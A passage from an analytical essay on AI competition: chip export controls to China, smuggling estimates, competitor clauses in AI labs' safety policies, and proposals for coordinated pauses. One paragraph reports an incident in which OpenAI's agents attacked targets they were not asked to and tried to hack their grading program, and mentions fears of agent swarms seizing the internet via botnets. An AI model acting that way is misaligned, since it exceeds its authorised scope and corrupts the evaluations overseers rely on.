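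The sales matter much less to Nvidia. China's licensed purchases were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. In November the company said it had stopped shipping these chips, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. It didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). According to AsiaOne's report of the same title (2026), the halt casts doubt on a special licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. If Chinese companies' supply of computing falls in 2027 while Nvidia stays out, that would show that Huawei didn't replace the missing chips.

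People who take the seller's side usually point to market share. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu thinks its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (June 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate the market, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an even stronger forecast. Even if these claims are all true, a rising share doesn't show that Huawei has replaced the missing Nvidia chips. Suppose China used to buy 70 units from Nvidia and 30 from Huawei. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei raises its output to 45, Huawei has the whole market but has replaced only 15 of Nvidia's 70 units.

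Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in running finished models than in training new ones. Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can move data than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 move about the same amount of data per dollar, assuming they sell for $20,000 and $40,000. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't finish a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

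Under the legal test, Huawei is clearly not a source of chips comparable to Blackwell. Its chips come closer to Hopper in quality, especially for running models, but it doesn't make enough of them unless China's military needs are small.

### ASML's machines and American satellites

An older export control shows how much a control's effect depends on other suppliers. ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest features on a chip. After American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping one to China in 2019, and China has not been able to buy one since. If ASML refuses a sale, no other seller can increase its output, so supply elasticity is zero until someone develops a rival machine.

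Export controls on chipmaking machines can delay China for a long time, but not forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype that produced the necessary extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Meanwhile, SMIC has found a partial substitute by using older machines to print each layer in several passes. This is slow and expensive, but Huawei relies on it for its chips.

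Satellite buyers could turn to suppliers outside the United States. After American companies helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches in the 1990s, Congress worried that they had passed on missile know-how. From 1999, it required the government to treat commercial communications satellites as weapons under export rules, even for customers in allied countries. European makers already built good satellites and could build more. One of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites designed to avoid the controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one for a Chinese customer in 2007.

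American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly 60% in the late 1990s to roughly 40% in the following decade, by industry estimates. The controls were not the only cause, since the market for communications satellites slumped in the same years and European companies were improving. But Congress came to think the rules had gone too far, and from 2014 the government loosened them for most countries, though not for China.

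AI chips are somewhere between these cases. As with satellites, Chinese buyers have another supplier, but it is weak, mainly because it can't buy EUV machines or enough foreign memory. The controls therefore support each other. If the United States restricted only finished chips, Huawei could buy the best tools and gain all of Nvidia's Chinese customers. If it restricted only the tools, Chinese labs could keep buying from Nvidia. A seller may be right that chip controls alone would achieve little, but that doesn't show that the controls as a whole achieve little.

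Huawei could still take customers from Nvidia outside China, as the European satellite makers did from their American rivals. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Huawei's interest in Malaysia and Egypt. For now, though, each chip Huawei sends abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese labs.

### How much of China's lag comes from a lack of chips

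An AI lab that says "China will pass us" has to assume that Chinese labs have enough computing power to catch up and take the lead. A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips turns into months. Suppose that the leaders' effective computing power, which combines the speed and number of their chips with the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold a year. Then a lab that has the same methods but a tenth of the chips will reach each level a year late:

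lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's computing power / follower's computing power)

If computing power grows tenfold a year, a follower with half the leader's computing power lags by 3.6 months, and one with a fifth lags by 8.4 months. The growth rate is only an illustration, and slower growth would make both lags longer.

Many Chinese labs have around a tenth of the computing power of a leading American lab, so on these figures they should be about a year behind. Depending on the test, they are 2 to 10 months behind. A shortage of chips could therefore explain the whole lag, although this doesn't prove that it does. Distillation, published research and good engineering may have made the lag shorter than expected.

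Chinese developers blame the chip shortage for holding them back. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% at most. He pointed out that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, while his own team used most of theirs to serve customers. Developers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but DeepSeek also used it to explain a specific weakness in its model.

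Amazon and Meta have trailed the leading labs without any such shortage, so skill and priorities clearly matter as well.

Even if chips explained the whole lag, controls might explain only part of it, because American companies would probably spend more on computing even without them. If Chinese labs would have a quarter of the leaders' computing power without controls and a tenth with them, the formula gives lags of 7.2 and 12 months, so the controls would add 4.8 months. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese labs would have without controls, but a delay of a few months seems more likely than zero or several years.

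Computing power also matters after a model exists. A lab that copied or stole the best model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of a rival's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, and would have to choose between using them to serve customers and using them for its own research. "China will pass us" can therefore be true of the best single model even if China can still do less AI work in total.

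### Smuggled and rented chips

Export controls lengthen China's lag only if they keep computing power out of Chinese hands, and a lot has got through. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is around a million chips if each one, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1.5 kilowatts. This is a rough conversion of one firm's estimate, but it suggests that smuggling has given China at least as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026.

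Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified about smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the chairman (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software to detect smuggled chips.

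The hearing didn't establish the most important number, which is how many chips went to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting them to China. McGuire reports that senators asked repeatedly and Huang didn't give an answer. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore firm. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it signed up Alibaba as a customer, borrowed billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Huang said in his statement that he didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating.

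Smuggling casts doubt on Huang's claim in April that the Chinese could make Nvidia's chips themselves. Smugglers charge extra for the legal risks they take, and buyers wouldn't normally pay that if a local factory sold something just as good. In his statement to the Senate, Huang also argued that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which makes sense only if the chips are hard to replace.

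Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, because until November it was often legal. A Chinese lab could send its training job over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia without the chips ever entering China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. That is a large effect for the first few weeks, although some of the delayed business may resume once companies have licences.

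| Where China gets computing power | How much | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | Growing, but short of memory |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | $2.4 billion in three months, or about 80,000 chips | Nvidia has stopped shipping them |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | More than 1.5 gigawatts in total, or about a million chips | Illegal, and Congress is investigating |
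| Chips rented abroad | Unknown, but the new rule has disrupted $12.58 billion of cloud business | Large data centres need a licence |

The rules still have gaps. McGuire points out that they don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States, and that one such company, Aivres, may have supplied Megaspeed after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list. A Chinese company could also try to spread its rentals over many data centres that each stay under the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, but enforcing it depends on someone discovering the links.

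Smuggled memory is a smaller worry than smuggled chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion.

### Self-supply and a more hostile rival

Critics say controls push China to build its own chip industry. They have a point, because Chinese labs that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei money and, perhaps more importantly, experience. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from its software, which has improved because leading AI developers keep finding its weak spots. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, although this has barely begun.

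This is a better argument for selling than "Huawei will do it anyway". The seller admits that a sale makes a difference but says the difference is good because it keeps Chinese developers from helping Huawei. Judging this argument requires comparing what Chinese labs would gain from Nvidia's chips now with what Huawei would lose later. The gain is fairly certain, but the loss is doubtful because China has been paying to build up its own chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls on AI chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If Beijing limits purchases from Nvidia to protect Huawei, selling more won't keep China dependent for long.

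China's own chip production will probably weaken the controls eventually. Epoch AI estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, around 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But China could do a great deal with that many chips, and a seller could then argue more credibly that Huawei would meet the demand anyway. Anyone who defends the controls as a way to gain time should therefore plan to use that time before about 2030.

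Controls can also make China more hostile. The day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban about a year later during a trade truce. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level cannot exceed its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If a control increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the limit stays at 0.4, so the control has not improved safety.

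The model doesn't measure how much hostility a real control causes, and the two governments still opened talks about AI in 2026. The United States could also offer to loosen its limits on chips in a negotiation. But the risk is greater when officials describe a control as a way to beat China rather than a way to gain time for safety, because only the second purpose allows for a deal in which China also slows down.

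### What a longer lead over lab D is worth

Suppose an export control halves D's computing power in the invented case. By the formula above, D's lag grows by 3.6 months, from 8 to 11.6. If smuggled and rented chips restore half of what D lost, the control adds only 1.5 months. If D's country then makes enough chips to restore half of the remaining loss, the control adds only 0.7 months. The added lag would also take time to appear, because D can keep using the chips it already has.

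Even the full 3.6 months wouldn't help A if it stopped alone, because B would still catch up after 2 months. A, B and C also wouldn't need the control for a joint 6-month pause, since D was already 8 months behind. The control matters more if D is closer than that. The table shows how long a 6-month pause would delay the frontier if D started out 3 months behind.

| Who pauses for 6 months | No control, D 3 months behind | Control, D 6.6 months behind |
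|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 months | 2 months |
| A and B | 3 months | 4 months |
| A, B and C | 3 months | 6 months |

The export control would let all three labs finish the repair before D passed them, instead of being passed halfway through. It would not help A if A did the repair alone.

The control is also useful insurance when nobody is sure how far behind D is. If D is equally likely to be 4 or 12 months behind, the average delay from a joint pause is 5 months. With the control adding 3.6 months in either case, D would be at least 7.6 months behind, and the average delay would rise to the full 6 months.

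A lab that asks for export controls and keeps racing should explain why. If its managers say they can't slow down because of China, a longer lead over China should let them slow down a little. If they don't, the real reason is probably a domestic rival. They may be right to worry about that rival, but then, instead of blaming D, they should say what B and C would have to do before A could stop racing.

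Controls could even speed up the race at home slightly. Nvidia is short of memory, so if it doesn't sell a chip to China, it can use the scarce parts to make chips for other customers, quite possibly A, B or C. The three labs wouldn't gain much, because China's licensed purchases were only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. But they would have more chips to race with, and B would still be 2 months behind A.

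## Checking what company safety policies say about competitors

Some AI companies' safety policies include a *competitor clause*, a passage that makes a commitment depend on what rivals do. These clauses state what rivals would have to do before the company slowed down or relaxed its own precautions. They turn the "someone else will do it anyway" argument into a written rule that outsiders can check. Anthropic's clauses deserve the most attention because they replaced a promise to pause.

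A reader of such a clause should look for answers to five questions:

1. What triggers it? Outsiders can see a rival's released model, but not its plans.
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. What evidence do they need, and is the company bound or free if the evidence is unclear?
4. What does the company have to make public?
5. What minimum of safety remains, whatever rivals do?

### Anthropic's promise to pause

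Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

From the start, the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions after consulting governments if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By March 2025, a footnote contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

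Anthropic could also change what the promise required. On May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but a promise to wait for protections constrains a company less if it can shorten the list just before a release.

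Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, lets the company go ahead when its protections fall short, unless one of a few conditions about its rivals applies. Until then, Anthropic had to pause in that situation unless it could point to an exception.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on several developers, so if a careful one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument combines the "worse hands" and "lost position" claims. It is more convincing for criminal misuse than for the danger that a lab's own AI agents will escape its control, because a pause reduces that danger whatever rivals do.

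Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still says that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore withdrew its promise because it expected the situation to arise. Although it makes sense to write rules before a crisis, Anthropic already had an exception for this situation and could have kept the promise until the exception applied.

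The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, its own plans include logging all critical development work, testing its models for bad intentions and publishing reports that an outside expert reviews. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, developers should make a strong argument that neither a state-backed thief nor their own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans are therefore a list of activities, with no level of risk that it promises not to exceed.

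The policy is stronger on disclosure. Suppose Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because rivals' models would pose that risk anyway. It must then publish four things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'
- how much that comparison affected its decision
- what good it expects to come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation

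If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The trust's decisions aren't always final. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

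### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises about rivals are in an appendix to the policy.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| In the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
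| Competitors with strong measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor's better safeguard | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

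A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It would do so if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

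The appendix doesn't cover the case Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. For cases like that, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

All three promises also bind the company only when there is clear or strong evidence, so if Anthropic knows little about its rivals, it is mostly free to carry on. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

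These clauses may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company's report on its newest model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The lead clause covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so half of the clause's trigger may already have been met, depending on when those future models are due.

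The other half of the condition, clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, is much harder to meet. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety. Anthropic could hardly have such evidence when OpenAI's scores are so close.

Anthropic has also redefined the threshold since February. To meet it under version 3.0, a model had to be able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The July version excludes cases where AI tools speed up research enormously but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But Anthropic can, with its board's approval, change the threshold it has to obey. It may also be late to notice that the threshold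 has been met. Zinner found that Anthropic told investors in November that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

### Lab A under Anthropic's rules

Suppose lab A in the invented case adopts Appendix A, and its next model will be "highly capable". Lab B will have an equally good one 2 months later. The lead clause binds A unless 2 months counts as "soon", which Anthropic doesn't define.

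If 2 months isn't "soon", A has to delay, but only while its lead is significant. Let *m* be the shortest lead, in months, that A's managers regard as significant. If B keeps its present pace, A loses a month of lead for every month it waits, so:

required delay = 2 − *m*

If *m* is 1 month, A waits 1 month and may then start again with 5 months of the repair left. Even if *m* is zero, A waits only 2 months. A would need a lead of 6 months plus *m* to be sure of finishing the repair under this clause.

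The clause about strong competitors could require far more of A. If B, C and D could all show that their models were safe, A would have to delay for the full 6 months the repair takes, even though B and C would overtake it. But if B's models have the same unsolved problem as A's, B can't make a strong argument for their safety, and the clause doesn't require A to delay.

D might also release A from the promise, because the clause depends on every competitor that will "soon" have such a model. If 8 months counts as soon and D is careless, A no longer has to match B and C, however careful they are. A generous reading of "soon" therefore loosens both clauses, making it harder to say that A is clearly in the lead and increasing the number of rivals that have to be safe before A must match them. A regulator should ask in advance how many months count as "soon".

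If B had a repair that A could install just as cheaply, A would have to seriously try to install it but could keep developing in the meantime.

If none of the clauses applied, A's managers could go ahead, but they might have to defend in writing the claim that stopping is pointless. They would have to compare A's safeguards with B's and get the board's approval. They could avoid this by judging that the risk across the industry wasn't high, or that rivals played no part in their reasoning. A board member should check both judgements first, because everything else the managers must disclose depends on them.

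### Other companies' clauses

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements, but only on four conditions. It had to:

- rigorously confirm that this had happened
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
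- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back that up

The burden of proof in OpenAI's clause is the reverse of Anthropic's. OpenAI needed firm evidence before it could relax its rules, so if it knew little about its rivals, it had to keep the stricter ones. The clause did less to limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. Staying ahead of a rival with almost no safeguards requires little, and only the condition about overall risk would have stopped OpenAI from going that low. OpenAI changed its safety rules again in the autumn of 2026, so anyone who relies on this clause should check that the current text still has all four conditions.

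Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was much vaguer. Google described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google didn't specify how many others would have to do so, or set conditions like OpenAI's.

Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could help terrorists just as much, Meta's model might no longer count as unique. A reader who looked only for passages about competitors would miss this implicit comparison, because it depends on the word "uniquely".

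### For and against conditional promises

The best argument for a conditional promise is that it can make joint restraint easier. Anthropic suggests that if developers invest in visible proof of their safety, promises to match one another may prevent an accidental "race to the bottom". This fits the stag hunt, a game in which each lab would rather hold back if the others do. A lab that promises in advance to hold back if its rivals do gives them a reason to hold back first.

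A company is also more likely to keep a promise that won't ruin it, and a strict promise to stop at a threshold gives staff a strong reason to decide that they haven't reached it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the research threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and the threshold is 2. Most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it. If reaching 2 meant an automatic pause, everyone who worked on that estimate would be under enormous pressure to keep it below 2.

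But this also counts against Anthropic's present policy, because crossing the threshold still makes outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted report and is one of the conditions that trigger two clauses in Appendix A. A conditional promise puts less pressure on the people who measure the danger, but only independent measurement would remove that pressure.

Critics worry most that one company's exception will trigger another's. Suppose each of five labs may relax a safeguard if a rival has already done so and its own step would add little to the total risk. If each step adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, every lab can call its own contribution small, but together they add about 5 points. The bandits in Glover's thought experiment reason the same way when each takes one bean from every plate.

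The chain could start if A wrongly believes that B has dropped a safeguard and drops its own. B can then cite A's decision to justify dropping the safeguard too. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down because they require rigorous confirmation and a public announcement that others can check. A good clause would also state when the stricter rule comes back. Otherwise, each exception could become permanent even if the rival that caused it restores its safeguards.

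Promises to match careful rivals may never take effect. If every lab waits for strong evidence that all the others are safe, none is bound until the problem is nearly solved. One lab has to accept a stricter rule first, before doing so is in its commercial interest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei grants that this works best from the front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as to better practices. That isn't worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. He also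 notes Amodei's admission that the strategy works from second place, but less powerfully. This weakens the claim that a careful lab has to lead, though a lab that fell much further back could still lose its influence.

Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as treating AI that improves itself as the core of its business plan, without which it would lose to its rivals. On that reading, Anthropic tells investors it needs the same capability that its safety policy treats as a danger. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement about this titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The title leaves little doubt that the signatories don't think a careful reputation excuses the race.

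### Is the careful company more careful?

Anthropic's argument for the new policy assumes that Anthropic is one of the "responsible developers". Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of responsibility than its policies are. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

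These decisions probably cost Anthropic sales, but turning away Chinese-controlled customers also protects the company from being copied. Holding back a release keeps a model from people who would misuse it, but the lab can still use that model to build the next one. To judge whether Anthropic reduced a danger that comes from AI research itself, we would need to know whether it slowed its internal work.

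Outside reviewers can check some of this. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR a private version of its risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. But METR (2026) discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may be true, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of its assessment. Anthropic asks for trust on the grounds that it is better than its rivals, and its fear of those rivals limits outside checks on it.

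A favourable review also doesn't establish that a company is more careful than its rivals unless somebody examines them in the same way. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and also judged that the dangers it considered were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a say in what METR could publish. The two reviews covered different models and questions, so they don't show which company is more careful.

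The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds people. The institute later condemned Anthropic despite having ranked it first, which is consistent if the best company in the industry is still far from safe enough.

A company with a better safety policy may not have a better-behaved model. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

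In 2025 there was a fairly good case that Anthropic was more careful than Meta or xAI. But its nearest rival was OpenAI, and the gap between them in the index was a third of a grade, which is a weak reason to take a catastrophic risk. These comparisons are all more than a year old, and a company that makes the "worse hands" claim now should cite current ones.

A company should also show that its presence improves what its rivals do. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they want the job. CA23, whose essay is mostly critical, also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

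Companies may be copying one another's safety policies. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the later ones. But if companies copy one another's promises, they can copy the exceptions too. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all written an exception for the case where a rival was less careful.

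## Getting rivals to hold back together

If lab A gains only 2 months by stopping alone, the obvious remedy is for A, B and C to stop together. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American labs said they favoured something like this. By December they had promised audits and regular meetings, but apparently no common limit on how fast any lab could develop AI.

Joint restraint needs five things:

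1. A shared limit, clear enough that two labs would agree on whether somebody had broken it.
2. A way to see whether everyone is keeping to it.
3. A response to cheating that costs the cheater more than it gained.
4. Legal permission, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
5. Coverage of every rival close enough to overtake the others while they hold back.

### Amodei's three steps

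Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets they hadn't been asked to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

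He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders such as METR get the access an employee has, check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Anthropic, by its own promise |
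| Coordination in democracies | Labs agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Nobody until the labs agree or a government orders it |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them | Nobody until governments agree |

The first step would let rivals check whether a lab was keeping a later promise to slow down. It doesn't slow anyone down by itself, since a lab can let evaluators in and still race. The second step contains the limit, but "unchecked" could imply a cap on speed or only a requirement that evaluators approve each new model.

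Amodei's year or two probably requires the third step as well. In the invented case, if lab D stays out and keeps its present pace, A, B and C can delay the frontier by 8 months at most, however long they stop. Slowing to half speed instead wouldn't lengthen the delay, because D would catch up after 16 months, when the three would have lost 8 months of progress. D might slow down with fewer new models to learn from, which would lengthen the delay, but the measured gaps between American and Chinese models are mostly shorter than 8 months.

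### What the other labs endorsed

At a staff meeting, Sam Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). When Amodei's essay appeared, Altman quickly pledged to bring in evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the "details need working through." The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) quoted all three and said it was unclear how far the companies would go.

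Altman's reply was the most specific, but it covered only the first step. On October 21, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by labs alongside government measures and promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

Many of the labs' staff had asked for less than Amodei did. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but didn't yet ask anyone to use it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter suggests that many people inside the labs would prefer to hold back if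 their rivals did too.

Critics saw Anthropic as protecting its own position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) said that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Amodei had proposed in an earlier essay letting the government block models that fail safety tests, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warned that such rules could keep out open-source competitors.

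This criticism is stronger against licences and compulsory tests than against a speed limit, because licences and tests cost a newcomer proportionately more. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier lets everyone else catch up. The labs could write a 6-month limit in two ways, and A would lose much more under one of them.

| A's lead after 6 months | Each lab stays at its present level | No lab may pass A's present level |
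|---|---|---|
| Over B | 2 months | None |
| Over C | 4 months | None |
| Over D, which hasn't joined | 2 months | 2 months |

Both versions delay the frontier by 6 months. The second gives B and C a good reason to join and counters the charge that A is protecting itself. It is also harder to police, because B is allowed to train new models for the first 2 months and an inspector has to judge when B has reached A's level, whereas under the first version any large training run breaks the agreement.

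Labs could instead limit the computing power they use for training, which is easier to measure than capability. But better methods would still let them improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every 8 months. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing would be 1.7 times as effective after 6 months. If leaders' effective computing power normally grows tenfold a year, as in the illustration used for chip shortages, that gain equals 2.7 months of ordinary progress. A 6-month cap on computing would therefore delay leaders by only about 3.3 months, and less if AI systems are now finding better methods faster.

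### OpenAI's two pauses

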